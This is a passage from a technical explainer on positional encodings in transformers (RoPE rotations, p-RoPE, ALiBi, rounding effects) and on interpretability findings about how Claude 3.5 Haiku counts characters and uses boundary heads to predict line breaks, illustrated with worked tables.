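At the faster rotation, a perfect match in content gets the lowest possible score at a distance of 31,000 tokens, but a high score again at 128,000. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably attend to its target at every position once the text is long enough. The rotation never repeats exactly over whole numbers of tokens, so it eventually comes arbitrarily close to every angle, including those at which the wrong token scores higher. They don't prove how long the text must be for this to happen. With a larger base, as in Llama 3, the problem starts at longer distances.

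Their own remedy, p-RoPE, stops the slowest pairs from rotating, so that those pairs compare content in the same way at any distance. The number p is the fraction of pairs that still rotate. They trained Gemma 2B models from scratch on texts of 8,000 tokens and measured perplexity on two datasets:

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
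| p-RoPE, slowest quarter unrotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| p-RoPE, slowest three quarters unrotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the slowest rotations did no harm, as Barbero and colleagues predicted. But it improved results only a tiny amount, and on Wikipedia even removing the fastest rotations helped slightly. The test is also weak evidence about long texts, because the slowest pair of dimensions rotates by less than one radian over 8,000 tokens.

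Google has since adopted the method for much longer texts, in the global layers of Gemma 4 31B. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 10 global layers, 50 local layers and a maximum text length of 256,000 tokens. The local layers can safely use ordinary RoPE because their windows cover only 1,024 tokens. In the global layers, a quarter of the pairs rotate, with a base of 1,000,000, and even the slowest of these completes a turn in about 200 tokens. No single pair can therefore show whether a token is 2,000 or 20,000 places back, though several pairs together might.

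### Rounding and RoPE

The formulas so far assume exact arithmetic, but most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It represents every whole number up to 256, but 257 rounds to 256. Between 32,768 and 65,536, it represents only multiples of 256. If a program stored positions in this format before computing the rotations, the tokens at positions 256 and 257 would get the same rotation.

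Programs can avoid this by computing the rotations in 32-bit precision. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding still matters in such programs, because they convert the rotated queries and keys to bfloat16 before multiplying them. In the earlier example of the fastest pair, the product was −0.416 for positions 5 and 3 and also for positions 12 and 10. If we round the rotated vectors to bfloat16 first, the products are −0.415 and −0.418, so the score depends slightly on absolute position.

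Researchers tested the effect of rounding on LLaMA-2 7B by adding a constant to every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. With exact arithmetic, RoPE would give the same attention after this shift. The attention changed in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit precision. Most of the change came from the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew with the length of the text. Rounding, like the causal mask, can therefore make a RoPE model depend on absolute position.

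They also trained models on 128,000-token sequences made of several documents, with a mask that prevented attention between documents. Restarting the position count at each document gave better long-text performance than counting continuously through the sequence. The two schemes are equivalent in exact arithmetic, so a consistent difference suggests that rounding affects training. This difference doesn't show that rounding causes most failures on long texts, and the explanation that the model learns to treat RoPE as partly absolute is still a hypothesis.

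Rounding also limits how far designers can raise the base. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation (2026)* derives a minimum base from the text length and a maximum from the numerical precision, and predicts a hard limit beyond about one million tokens. Above the maximum base, the slowest pairs rotate too little per token for the number format to represent the change. These pairs can't distinguish neighbouring positions, but p-RoPE shows that a pair that doesn't rotate can still be useful for matching content.

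### ALiBi weights that become zero

ALiBi has no angles to misalign, but its penalty grows without limit. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, point out that the exponential in the softmax eventually becomes too small for the number format. In bfloat16, it leaves the format's normal range at a score of about −87 and becomes zero at about −92. They call the distance at which a head reaches the limit its blindness distance:

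```
blindness distance ≈ 87.3 / m        (m = the head's slope, content scores set to 0)
```

In BLOOM, the distance limit ranges from 124 tokens for the steepest slope to 22,358 for the flattest. In a layer with BLOOM's 16 slopes, 36.6% of the attention weights for a token at position 2,048 are beyond their slope's limit. Measurements in trained models gave similar proportions.

The zeros themselves may do no harm. With BLOOM's steepest slope, a token only 20 places back gets less than a millionth of the current token's weight if their content scores are equal, so replacing an even smaller weight with zero barely changes the output. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the zeros may matter more during training, because a zero blocks the small learning signal that a tiny weight would pass back, but they did not test this.

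In one experiment, 148-million-parameter models trained with different penalties were tested on retrieving a password. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, first for distances within the training length of 2,048 tokens and then for distances up to twice that.

| Penalty | Password before filler text | Password inside a document |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi | 0.93, then 0.08 | 0.68, then 0.20 |
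| Slopes that avoid zeros up to 2,048 tokens | 0.98, then 0.17 | 0.48, then 0.02 |
| Logarithm of distance | 0.95, then 0.77 | 0.41, then 0.03 |

The second row beats the first only on the easier task, whereas it should win on both if zeros were the main problem. The logarithm changes much more than the zeros. At a slope of 0.7, it gives a token 1,000 places back about 0.8% of the current token's weight, while standard ALiBi gives it practically none. This helps a model find a password in repetitive filler, but apparently not among the competing content of a real document.

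### Rankings that reverse with distance

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) give the most pessimistic account of RoPE in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. They prove that as texts grow longer, the probability that an attention head fails to favour a nearby position over a much more distant one approaches 50%. The probability that a key scores higher than another at one distance but lower at a different distance also approaches 50%.

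A follow-up with two of the same authors, Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, helps explain the 50%. Take a query and two keys, and vary the distance while keeping the content fixed. Over a long text, the fast pairs complete many turns, so their contribution to the difference between the two scores behaves like random noise with mean zero and variance U²/2, where U measures their combined size. The slow pairs hardly turn and contribute a nearly constant lead μ for the better match. The proportion of distances at which the ranking reverses is then approximately

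```
P(reversal) ≈ Φ(−√2 μ / U)        (Φ = the standard normal distribution function)
```

With μ = 1, the ranking reverses at 8% of distances when U = 1 and at 32% when U = 3. As the text grows, pairs that used to be slow also complete full turns and become part of the noise. Once no constant lead remains, both orders are equally likely.

A head could avoid reversals by relying on slow pairs alone, but it could not then distinguish neighbouring positions. This is why Du and colleagues find that a larger base makes it easier for heads to distinguish tokens but harder to distinguish positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison must fail in one way or the other beyond some length.

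Current models may be far from the 50% limit. In a 32,768-token text with Llama 3's base, the fastest pair completes over 5,000 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of a turn, so some of the lead can persist. Unrotated pairs, as in Gemma 4, keep their lead at any length. Different heads can also specialize in position or content, although Du and colleagues report that multiple heads and layers are not enough to overcome the limits. The loss of locality they report matters only for heads that favoured nearby tokens in the first place, and RoPE alone doesn't guarantee that preference.

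Wu and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B across 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversals than the other tasks, and retrieval among several keys was more prone to weak distinctions between neighbours. The researchers then changed the strength of the fast pairs in selected heads or stopped those pairs from rotating. Accuracy rose in 31 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25. These results show that the fast pairs affect the models' answers. However, the gains come from the best of several adjustments tried on the same examples, so they overstate the likely gains on new ones.

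### Dropping the rotations, or learning them

Models without position encodings (NoPE) might do better on long texts if rotations cause trouble there, but they learn more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the start of training, when all token vectors are small and similar. Without position encodings, attention is then nearly uniform, and the gradients that would create a current-token or previous-token head are much weaker than with RoPE.

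They therefore trained a model with RoPE on 14 billion tokens, removed the rotations from every layer, and continued training for another 2 billion tokens at the original text length. The final model matched the perplexity of one that had kept RoPE throughout. The table gives its success rates on three retrieval tasks at twice the training length.

| Model | Several keys requested | One key requested | All values for one key |
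|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| RoPE, then removed | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

A model can learn with explicit distances and later work without them, relying on the causal mask for word order. The NoPE model performs nearly as well on two of the three tasks, so much of the advantage over YaRN on those tasks seems to come from having no rotations at test time. Even the best model fails on more than half the trials, which suggests that removing unfamiliar angles does not solve other problems, such as dilution.

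AdaRoPE keeps the rotations but lets each head learn its own frequencies. In Wang and colleagues' window task, with a 32-token window centred 512 tokens back, a head with standard RoPE relied mainly on one of its four pairs of dimensions and barely used the rest. With learned frequencies, the head used all four and was more accurate. Chiang and Yogatama, in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, also found that some dimensions are of little use for long-distance retrieval under RoPE.

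AdaRoPE also lets each head learn how much to sharpen its attention as texts grow, by multiplying its scores by a factor proportional to

```
[ ln(1 + L / L₀) ]^γ        (for L ≥ L₀, a reference length)
```

A head that retrieves one token needs a larger γ than a head that averages over the whole text. During pretraining, the average γ was highest in the first layer and settled at around 0.1 in later layers. At that value, increasing a text from the reference length to 16 times that length raises scores by only about 15%.

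## How does a model count the characters since the last line break?

Position encodings and positional heads measure distance in tokens. Much of the text that models train on, such as email archives, source code and court rulings, has lines wrapped at a fixed width. To predict where those lines end, a model needs a count of characters, which position encodings don't supply. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model computes this count. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

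### Text wrapped at a fixed width

Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and inserted new ones at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, ending each line at the last word boundary within the width. The width isn't written anywhere in the text, but by the third line Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

A few lines are enough because the width must be at least the length of each line but too small to also fit a space and the next word. One of the paper's examples is the opening sentence of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. In the table, which describes its four full lines, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token.

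| Line | Tokens | Characters | Next word | Possible widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four" to "our" | 7 | 34 | fathers | 34 to 41 |
| "fathers" to "continent," | 7 | 40 | a | 40 or 41 |
| "a" to "and" | 9 | 39 | dedicated | 39 to 48 |
| "dedicated" to "all" | 6 | 37 | men | 37 to 40 |

After the second line only 40 and 41 remain, and the fourth line rules out 41. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish whether Haiku fully uses these limits.

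The number of tokens in a line is a poor substitute for its length. The third line has the most tokens but is not the longest. The four lines average 5.2 characters per token, so an estimate based on token count alone would give the fourth line 31 characters instead of 37. By that estimate, "men" would fit with five characters to spare, but it is one character too long.

### Reading the count from hidden states

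A linear probe predicts the character count from Haiku's hidden states after the second layer (layer 1) with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were evenly distributed from 1 to 150, that would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a probe to classify hidden states into the 150 possible counts, and its root-mean-square error was 5.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the number of tokens since the newline predicts the character count fairly well. If token lengths average 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5, the number of tokens alone would explain about 94% of the variance in counts from 1 to 150. An R² of 0.985 leaves 1.5% unexplained instead of about 6%, so under this assumption the hidden states must contain some information about token lengths.

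The probe's success doesn't show that the hidden states lie along a straight line, either. A linear probe could read position perfectly from the ideal helix described earlier for GPT-2 by using the coordinate along the axis, even though the other two coordinates trace a circle.

Sparse features gave a better idea of the shape. Gurnee and colleagues had trained a crosscoder with 10 million features on Haiku. In one prompt, they noticed two features that seemed to be active at particular character counts, roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. They then averaged every feature's activity at each count and found ten whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each of the ten is active over one stretch of the line. The stretches overlap, so two features are active for most counts, and they get wider further along the line. The paper compares these features to place cells, neurons that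 are active when an animal is in a particular place.

Because of this widening, the features distinguish 10 from 15 characters more sharply than 110 from 115. This would make sense if the count is a sum of imprecise token lengths, because the errors would accumulate as the line gets longer.

Some of the features that track the character count also depend on the line width or on how close the end of the line is. For example, three features are active over roughly the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters after the last line break. One is active at all line widths, another mainly in texts with long lines, and the third mainly when the end of the line is near.

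Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden states at each of the 150 counts and applied PCA to the averages. The top six principal components capture 95% of the variance. The averages form a curve that resembles a helix in the top three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten features reproduce this curve well, with slight kinks near the direction of each feature. A count between two kinks corresponds to a mixture of the neighbouring features, so ten features can represent 150 counts.

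The 95% figure applies only to the averages. Individual hidden states also vary with the words, the topic and much else, and the six dimensions capture only part of that variation.

Gurnee and colleagues needed sparse features to find all this. They had first tried probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They were training probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't expect the line width to be represented only at newlines. According to T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the count in open models is most readable between layers 3 and 18, somewhat later than in Haiku.

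### Does Haiku use this curve?

To test whether the curve matters, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the top PCA directions of the averages from the hidden states at a single early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions. Directions found by PCA can contain unrelated information too, but deleting that information should have damaged other predictions as well. The effect was much more specific than in the Pythia models described earlier, where deletions damaged the prediction of ordinary text in general.

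Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing three such directions from layer 5 raised the average error in where the model broke 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing random directions had no effect. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer during training and found that the curve emerges abruptly, at about the time the model starts to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the curve's directions did no harm early in training but did increasing harm as the curve took shape.

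Deletion shows that the directions matter for newlines, but not that they work as a count. For that, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count to a chosen value. They used a prompt wrapped at 50 characters in which the last line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the line should break. They then replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

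```
h → h − μ(42) + μ(c)          (μ(c) = average hidden state at count c)
```

They did this in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens of the prompt. The count at the second-to-last token has to be smaller than at the last one, so they set it six characters lower. "aluminum." would fit on the line at a count of 40 or less. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the average was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

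This is strong evidence that later layers use these six dimensions to get the line position, but weaker evidence that the position is measured purely in characters. The average state at 38 characters comes from tokens that are, on average, about one token closer to the newline than those at 42, so the replacement also changes the apparent number of tokens. For large changes, the average state may also contain information about the line width, because a count of 120, for example, occurs only in texts with lines at least 120 characters wide. The best evidence that Haiku's count depends on characters comes from the heads that compute it.

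### Why adding is difficult for an attention head

The character count is the sum of the lengths of all tokens since the newline, and those lengths are available at the input. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's token embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages formed a circular pattern in the top two PCA dimensions and oscillated in the third, and these three dimensions hold 70% of the variance. Haiku also has sparse features in layer 0 for short, medium and long tokens, with overlapping ranges. Some common tokens activate none of these features, possibly because features specific to those tokens also encode their length.

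Adding up the token lengths is harder because attention weights sum to 1, so a head computes an average. A head that attends evenly to five four-character tokens gives the same output as one that attends evenly to ten, although the character counts are 20 and 40.

The newline offers a way around this. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical head that gives each token since the newline a fixed share of attention, α, and leaves the rest on the newline. The newline's value is zero, and every other token's value is proportional to its length. After j tokens with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓⱼ, the output is

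```
(1 − αj) · 0 + α (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) = α × character count
```

Suppose each token after the newline gets a fraction α = 0.02 of the attention, and the line so far has three tokens of 7, 4 and 9 characters. The newline gets the remaining 94%, and the output is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4. A fourth token of 5 characters raises it to 0.5. The newline acts as an attention sink. Without it, the other tokens would share all the attention, and the head would output their average length instead of a multiple of their total length. A line can have at most 1/α tokens, here 50, before the newline's attention reaches zero.

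Softmax with constant scores only approximates this head. If the exponential of the newline's score is 50 times that of any other token, each other token gets 1/51 of the attention when the line has one such token but only 1/70 when it has 20. At 20 tokens the output would be almost 30% too low. A model could compensate by making the scores depend on the distance from the newline.

### How the heads in layer 0 count

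Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's heads use the newline as a sink, but differently from the hypothetical head. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head in layer 0 attends only to the newline. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens until the newline gets none. The number of tokens before attention starts to leave the newline, s, and the largest number of recent tokens that the head covers, r, both differ from head to head.

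Full attention to the newline therefore indicates that the line has at most about s tokens, and no attention to it indicates at least s + r. The OV circuit converts this into characters, at about 4 per token:

```
attention all on the newline:     output favours counts near  4s
attention all on other tokens:    output favours counts near  4(s + r),
                                  higher if the tokens are long, lower if they are short
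```

When a head divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output is a weighted average of their contributions. Attending only to the newline at the start of a line also keeps tokens from the previous line out of that average.

One of these heads, head 1 in layer 0, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line and then to roughly the last four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and reduces support for 30 to 80. This is sensible because a line with so few tokens has about 15 characters and rarely more than 30. Once the newline gets no attention, the output favours a count of about 40, which is the length of eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. The output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35 if the attended tokens have fewer than four characters, and towards counts above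 40 if they have five or more.

The correction for token length makes this a count of characters rather than a rescaled count of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found the correction in the weights by passing the average embedding for each token length through the head's OV circuit and comparing the result with the directions of the count probes. Most of the heads also attend more to long tokens, which gives those tokens more influence on the output.

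Measuring characters thus depends on token distance. A head has to detect that the current token is four tokens past the newline before it can treat that distance as about 16 characters. Gurnee and colleagues measured how attention shifts away from the newline as the line gets longer, but they didn't trace this pattern to how Haiku encodes position.

### A worked example with an invented head

The following head is not one of Haiku's. It has s = 4 and r = 4, and its output is a single number instead of a vector. For the first four tokens, the newline gets all the attention. Each token after that takes a quarter of it, and once the newline has none left, the head attends evenly to the last four tokens. The values are

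```
newline:                        16
token with ℓ characters:        32 + 4(ℓ − 4)
```

Applied to the third line of the Gettysburg example, with each space belonging to the word after it, the head gives these estimates:

| Token | Length | Attention to newline | Estimate | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| new | 4 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| nation | 7 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| , | 1 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
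| conceived | 10 | 0.75 | 26 | 23 |
| in | 3 | 0.5 | 29 | 26 |
| Liberty | 8 | 0.25 | 37 | 34 |
| , | 1 | 0 | 38 | 35 |
| and | 4 | 0 | 32 | 39 |

At "conceived", for example, the newline contributes 0.75 × 16 = 12 and the word itself 0.25 × 56 = 14, which makes 26.

From the fourth token to the eighth, the estimate is 3 too high because the head counts 16 characters in the first four tokens instead of 13, then adds the lengths of the next four correctly. Without the correction for length, every token would have the value 32, and the estimate at "Liberty" would be 28, which is 6 too low.

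The head isn't much use outside that range. It can't distinguish the first four tokens. At "and", its estimate falls from 38 to 32 even though the line has grown, because the long word "conceived" is no longer one of the last four tokens. On a longer line, the estimate would stay near 32, varying with the lengths of the most recent tokens.

### Why several heads share the work

Haiku's counting heads have different values of s, so their attention leaves the newline at different points in the line. One head's output is still changing after another's has stopped, so together the heads can track the character count over more of the line than any one of them could.

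Combining the heads' outputs also explains the curve. Apart from the corrections for length, each head's output moves in a straight line from one value vector towards another as its attention shifts from the newline to other tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues plotted the outputs of the layer 0 heads separately, each lay close to a straight line. The curve appeared only when they added the outputs together.

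Three more invented heads show how this happens. Each covers four tokens, and they start to shift attention away from the newline after 0, 4 and 8 tokens, respectively. Each head writes in a direction perpendicular to the others, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as its attention to the newline falls.

| Tokens since newline | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
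| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The summed output follows a path of straight segments with corners at 4 and 8 tokens. If the heads' ranges overlap, as they do in Haiku, the corners are rounded.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a bent path is useful because it keeps counts apart without very long vectors. In the table, every two tokens move the sum by 0.5, but after 12 tokens it is only 1.7 from its starting point. If those steps all went in one direction, it would be 3 away. Over 150 counts the difference is much larger. Commenters proposed the same explanation for the helix in GPT-2's position embeddings. The curve also has ripples, which may result from fitting many counts into a few dimensions.

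To measure how well the heads count together, Gurnee and colleagues summed the outputs of five important heads in layer 0 and chose the count whose probe direction best matched the sum. These estimates had an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with eleven heads from layers 0 and 1.

The R² of 0.93 for layer 0 doesn't show that the correction for length works well, because the rough calculation above suggests that the number of tokens alone might score at least as high. The evidence for the correction is in the weights, and the higher scores after layer 1 suggest that it becomes more effective in that layer.

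### What layer 1 adds

The heads in layer 1 work much like those in layer 0, but with better information. The hidden state of every earlier token in the line now contains the token's length and a rough estimate of the number of characters from the line break to that token. A layer 1 head can combine the estimates from several recent tokens. At "and" in the invented example, the layer 0 head no longer counted "conceived", but the hidden state at "Liberty" still contains an estimate that includes it.

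The inputs to layer 1 already lie on a curve, so each head's output can be curved too. Adding the heads' outputs gives a more sharply bent curve, on which neighbouring counts are easier to distinguish. The sharpening continues after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues trained count probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and found that the probe directions for neighbouring counts became less alike with each layer, although those for some counts further apart became more alike.

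Haiku seems to need this extra precision. In the "aluminum" prompt, the word is only two characters too long for the line, yet Haiku gives the newline a probability of 79%. A typical error of 5 characters would make it hard to tell that the word doesn't fit. But that error is an average over all counts up to 150, and it is probably smaller at a count of 42, where the features are narrower.

Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this explanation because attention heads had four times as much effect on the representation of the count. The MLPs' effect is still not negligible, and it may account for some of the difference between the 0.97 for the eleven heads and the 0.985 for the full hidden state. The difference could also be due to the method, because the two numbers come from different ways of reading the count.

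Gurnee and colleagues also do not report replacing the outputs of individual counting heads to see whether the count changes as the explanation predicts. The causal tests establish that Haiku uses the count, but the evidence for how the heads compute it comes mainly from their weights, attention patterns and outputs. One experiment supports the role of the newline. In records of code changes, "@@" marks the start of a section, where a new count might begin. Inserting "@@" into ordinary wrapped text drew the attention of some of the heads that measure lines away from the newline and made Haiku less likely to break the line correctly.

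### Measuring a line that has ended

To know how much room is left, the model also needs the line width, which it has to infer from earlier lines. Haiku has separate features for this at newline tokens, which activate according to the length of the line that just ended. The computation resembles the character count, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it uses a partly different set of heads. They suggest that the usual pattern of attending to the last newline needs to change when the current token is itself a newline, because the head then has to attend to the newline before it.

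Llama 3.1 70B stores lengths in a similar place. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found that the model stores the length of a quoted string at the closing delimiter and later uses that length to predict where another string will end.

How Haiku combines the lengths of several lines into one width is unknown. Gurnee and colleagues mention that it could use the longest line so far or an average of recent lines, with more weight on the latest. The longest of the four full Gettysburg lines has 40 characters, which is the true width, while even a plain average gives only 37.5. A model that used the average would have to allow for the unused space at the ends of lines. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't study how Haiku handles texts whose line width changes partway through, where the longest line so far could be misleading.

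## How does a model know that a line is about to end?

To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Suppose the Gettysburg Address, again wrapped at 40 characters, follows other text with the same wrapping, so the model already has evidence of the width. "Four score and seven years ago our" uses 34 characters and leaves 6. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 characters including the space before it, so the line breaks after "our".

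| Line so far | Character count | Characters remaining | Next word, with its space | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four" to "our" | 34 | 6 | fathers (8) | newline |
| "fathers" to "this" | 29 | 11 | continent, (11) | continent |
| "dedicated" to "that" | 33 | 7 | all (4) | all |
| "dedicated" to "all" | 37 | 3 | men (4) | newline |

A line with six characters left has room for "men" but not for "fathers", so predicting a line break requires both the remaining space and the length of the next word. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Haiku combines these in two stages. About a third of the way through its layers, it has features for the number of characters remaining, which don't depend on the next word. Later features combine that number with the length of the word Haiku is about to predict.

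### Newlines hold the width

At newlines, Haiku has features for line width, which cover overlapping ranges as its character-count features do. The newline before "Four" therefore represents the length of the line it ends, which we can take to be 40.

Haiku can use an attention score to compare the count with the width, without copying the width to every token of the next line. The query comes from the current token, whose hidden state contains the count, and the key comes from the newline, whose hidden state contains the width. A head can attend to the newline strongly when the two numbers are close and weakly when they are far apart. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "boundary heads" for heads that do this.

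They found the first one with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on one prompt. To see why a head attends where it does, they used a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe. If each hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions, then the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

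```
score ≈ Σ fₐ g_b (dₐᵀ W_QᵀW_K d_b)

fₐ, dₐ   = activity and direction of feature a at the current token
g_b, d_b = activity and direction of feature b at the attended token
```

The formula leaves out constants and anything the features don't capture. The feature that contributed most at the newline was active after lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the one that contributed most at the current token was active for character counts of 35 to 50.

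The heads that measure lines also have other uses. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined an early head in Haiku that attends from each newline to the previous one and helps compute the width between them. The same head attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which Haiku's tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours. The head can write a line width in one direction and information about a year in another, so later layers can tell them apart. But deleting the whole head to test its role in line breaking would also disrupt the other two behaviours.

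### Rotating the count to match the width

An invented head shows how the comparison can work. Suppose the hidden states place both the count and the width on a circle, at 4 degrees per character. The head's weights rotate the count forward by 24 degrees, which is six characters:

```
query for count i:    ( cos 4°(i + 6),  sin 4°(i + 6) )
key for width k:      ( cos 4°k,        sin 4°k )

query · key = cos 4°(k − i − 6)
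```

The result depends only on k − i, the number of characters left on the line, and is largest when six remain. This resembles the RoPE construction for attending to a token at a fixed distance, except that the angles represent character counts instead of token positions, and the head has learned the rotation.

In the table below, the head multiplies the cosine by 40, and the newline competes with one other token, whose score is fixed at 37.

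| Token | Character count | Characters remaining | Cosine | Attention to newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 36 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| score | 10 | 30 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| and | 14 | 26 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| seven | 20 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| years | 26 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| ago | 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| our | 34 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On an 80-character line, the same head would respond most at a count of 74, without needing separate weights for each width. Its OV circuit can copy information about the separator the head attends to, so this kind of head could also work for text divided by double newlines or pipe symbols.

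This circle repeats after 90 characters, so on a 100-character line the head would respond as strongly at a count of 4 as at 94. Haiku's count curve occupies about six dimensions, which gives it room to keep such counts apart.

### Evidence for the rotation in Haiku

To test whether Haiku's weights perform such a rotation, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the line width, like the 150 they had for the character count. They then computed the cosine similarity between every count direction and every width direction, first in the residual stream and then after applying the boundary head's query and key matrices.

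In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the width of the same value, but the similarity never exceeded about 0.25. Applying the head's matrices made each count most similar to a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

A head has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so high similarity between some pairs would be unremarkable. But the best matches lie at a small, fairly consistent offset across widths, as the invented head requires. Weaker matches also occur at some wrong widths, because the curve coils through only a few dimensions, but the softmax can suppress them. A newline that scores 10 points below another gets about 1/22,000 of its weight.

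These similarities are computed from weights and probe directions, so they predict what the head should do on real text. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly several boundary heads attend to the newline. Each head's attention peaked at a particular number of characters remaining.

It is less clear whether other models have boundary heads. T-Tech reproduced the count in open models but did not test this step. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for related behaviour in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 4B, using quantities such as indentation depth and table rows. Its twist score measures how much a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between average hidden states. For indentation, the score reached 0.80 in Qwen but at most 0.33 in Gemma, and the Qwen heads kept the depths roughly in order. However, a pure rotation would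 score 0 because it leaves all distances unchanged. The score therefore detects changes in a curve's shape, but not the shift that lets a boundary head compare two curves.

### Why one dimension is not enough

Suppose Haiku stored the count as a single number along one direction and the width as a single number along another. Gurnee and colleagues argue that an attention head could then only multiply the two. A high product would not indicate that the line is nearly full. A count of 34 and a width of 40 give 1,360 with 6 characters remaining, while a count of 20 and a width of 80 give 1,600 with 60 remaining.

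This argument is slightly too strong, because a head can also use constants. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction for token distance works here too:

```
(i, 1) · (1, −k) = i − k
```

This score rises by one point per character and reaches zero when the line is full. If another token with a fixed score competes for the head's attention, the rising score could act as a threshold. But for a given width, the score is linear in i, so it can't peak when six characters remain and then fall. If the head can attend to several earlier newlines, it will always attend most to the one that ended the shortest line. A head that responds most at a chosen number of characters remaining needs at least one more dimension.

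Extra dimensions help only if a single matrix can move every count along the curve by about the same number of characters, as with the ideal helix described earlier for GPT-2. Most tangled curves don't allow this, but curves built from sines and cosines do. Gurnee and colleagues found that sines and cosines describe Haiku's count curve nearly as well as PCA, explaining at most 10% less variance with the same number of components. The fit isn't exact, partly because the curve distinguishes high counts less finely than low ones.

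### Several heads with different offsets

Haiku's boundary head 0 produces similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain, so its output alone is ambiguous. We would expect this from a response that rises to a peak and then falls, since it passes through most values twice. The difference matters for the next token because almost any word fits when 17 characters remain, but with 5, a word can have at most four letters.

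Head 0's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain on the line. Haiku resolves this ambiguity with other heads in the same layer, which have different offsets and whose outputs differ between those two cases. Head 0's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's when 10 to 20 remain, and head 2's when 5 to 15 remain.

Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is a curve, as with the counting heads in layer 0. This curve lies in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variance in the representation, and the numbers of characters remaining are fairly evenly spaced along it. The character count needs more dimensions because its representation has to distinguish up to 150 values, while fewer than 40 values matter for the characters remaining.

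After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must be others, since one head's nearly straight output could not produce the curve. They then found sets of boundary heads at several layers of Haiku, usually with about three heads each. An appendix compares three heads with different offsets. One matches each count to about the same width, one to a larger width and one to a smaller width. The third head may still be useful, since its attention to the newline could keep rising until the line is full.

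### Changing the number of characters remaining

Gurnee and colleagues tested the two-dimensional representation in the same ways they tested the character count. Deleting the two-dimensional representation raised the loss sharply when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise.

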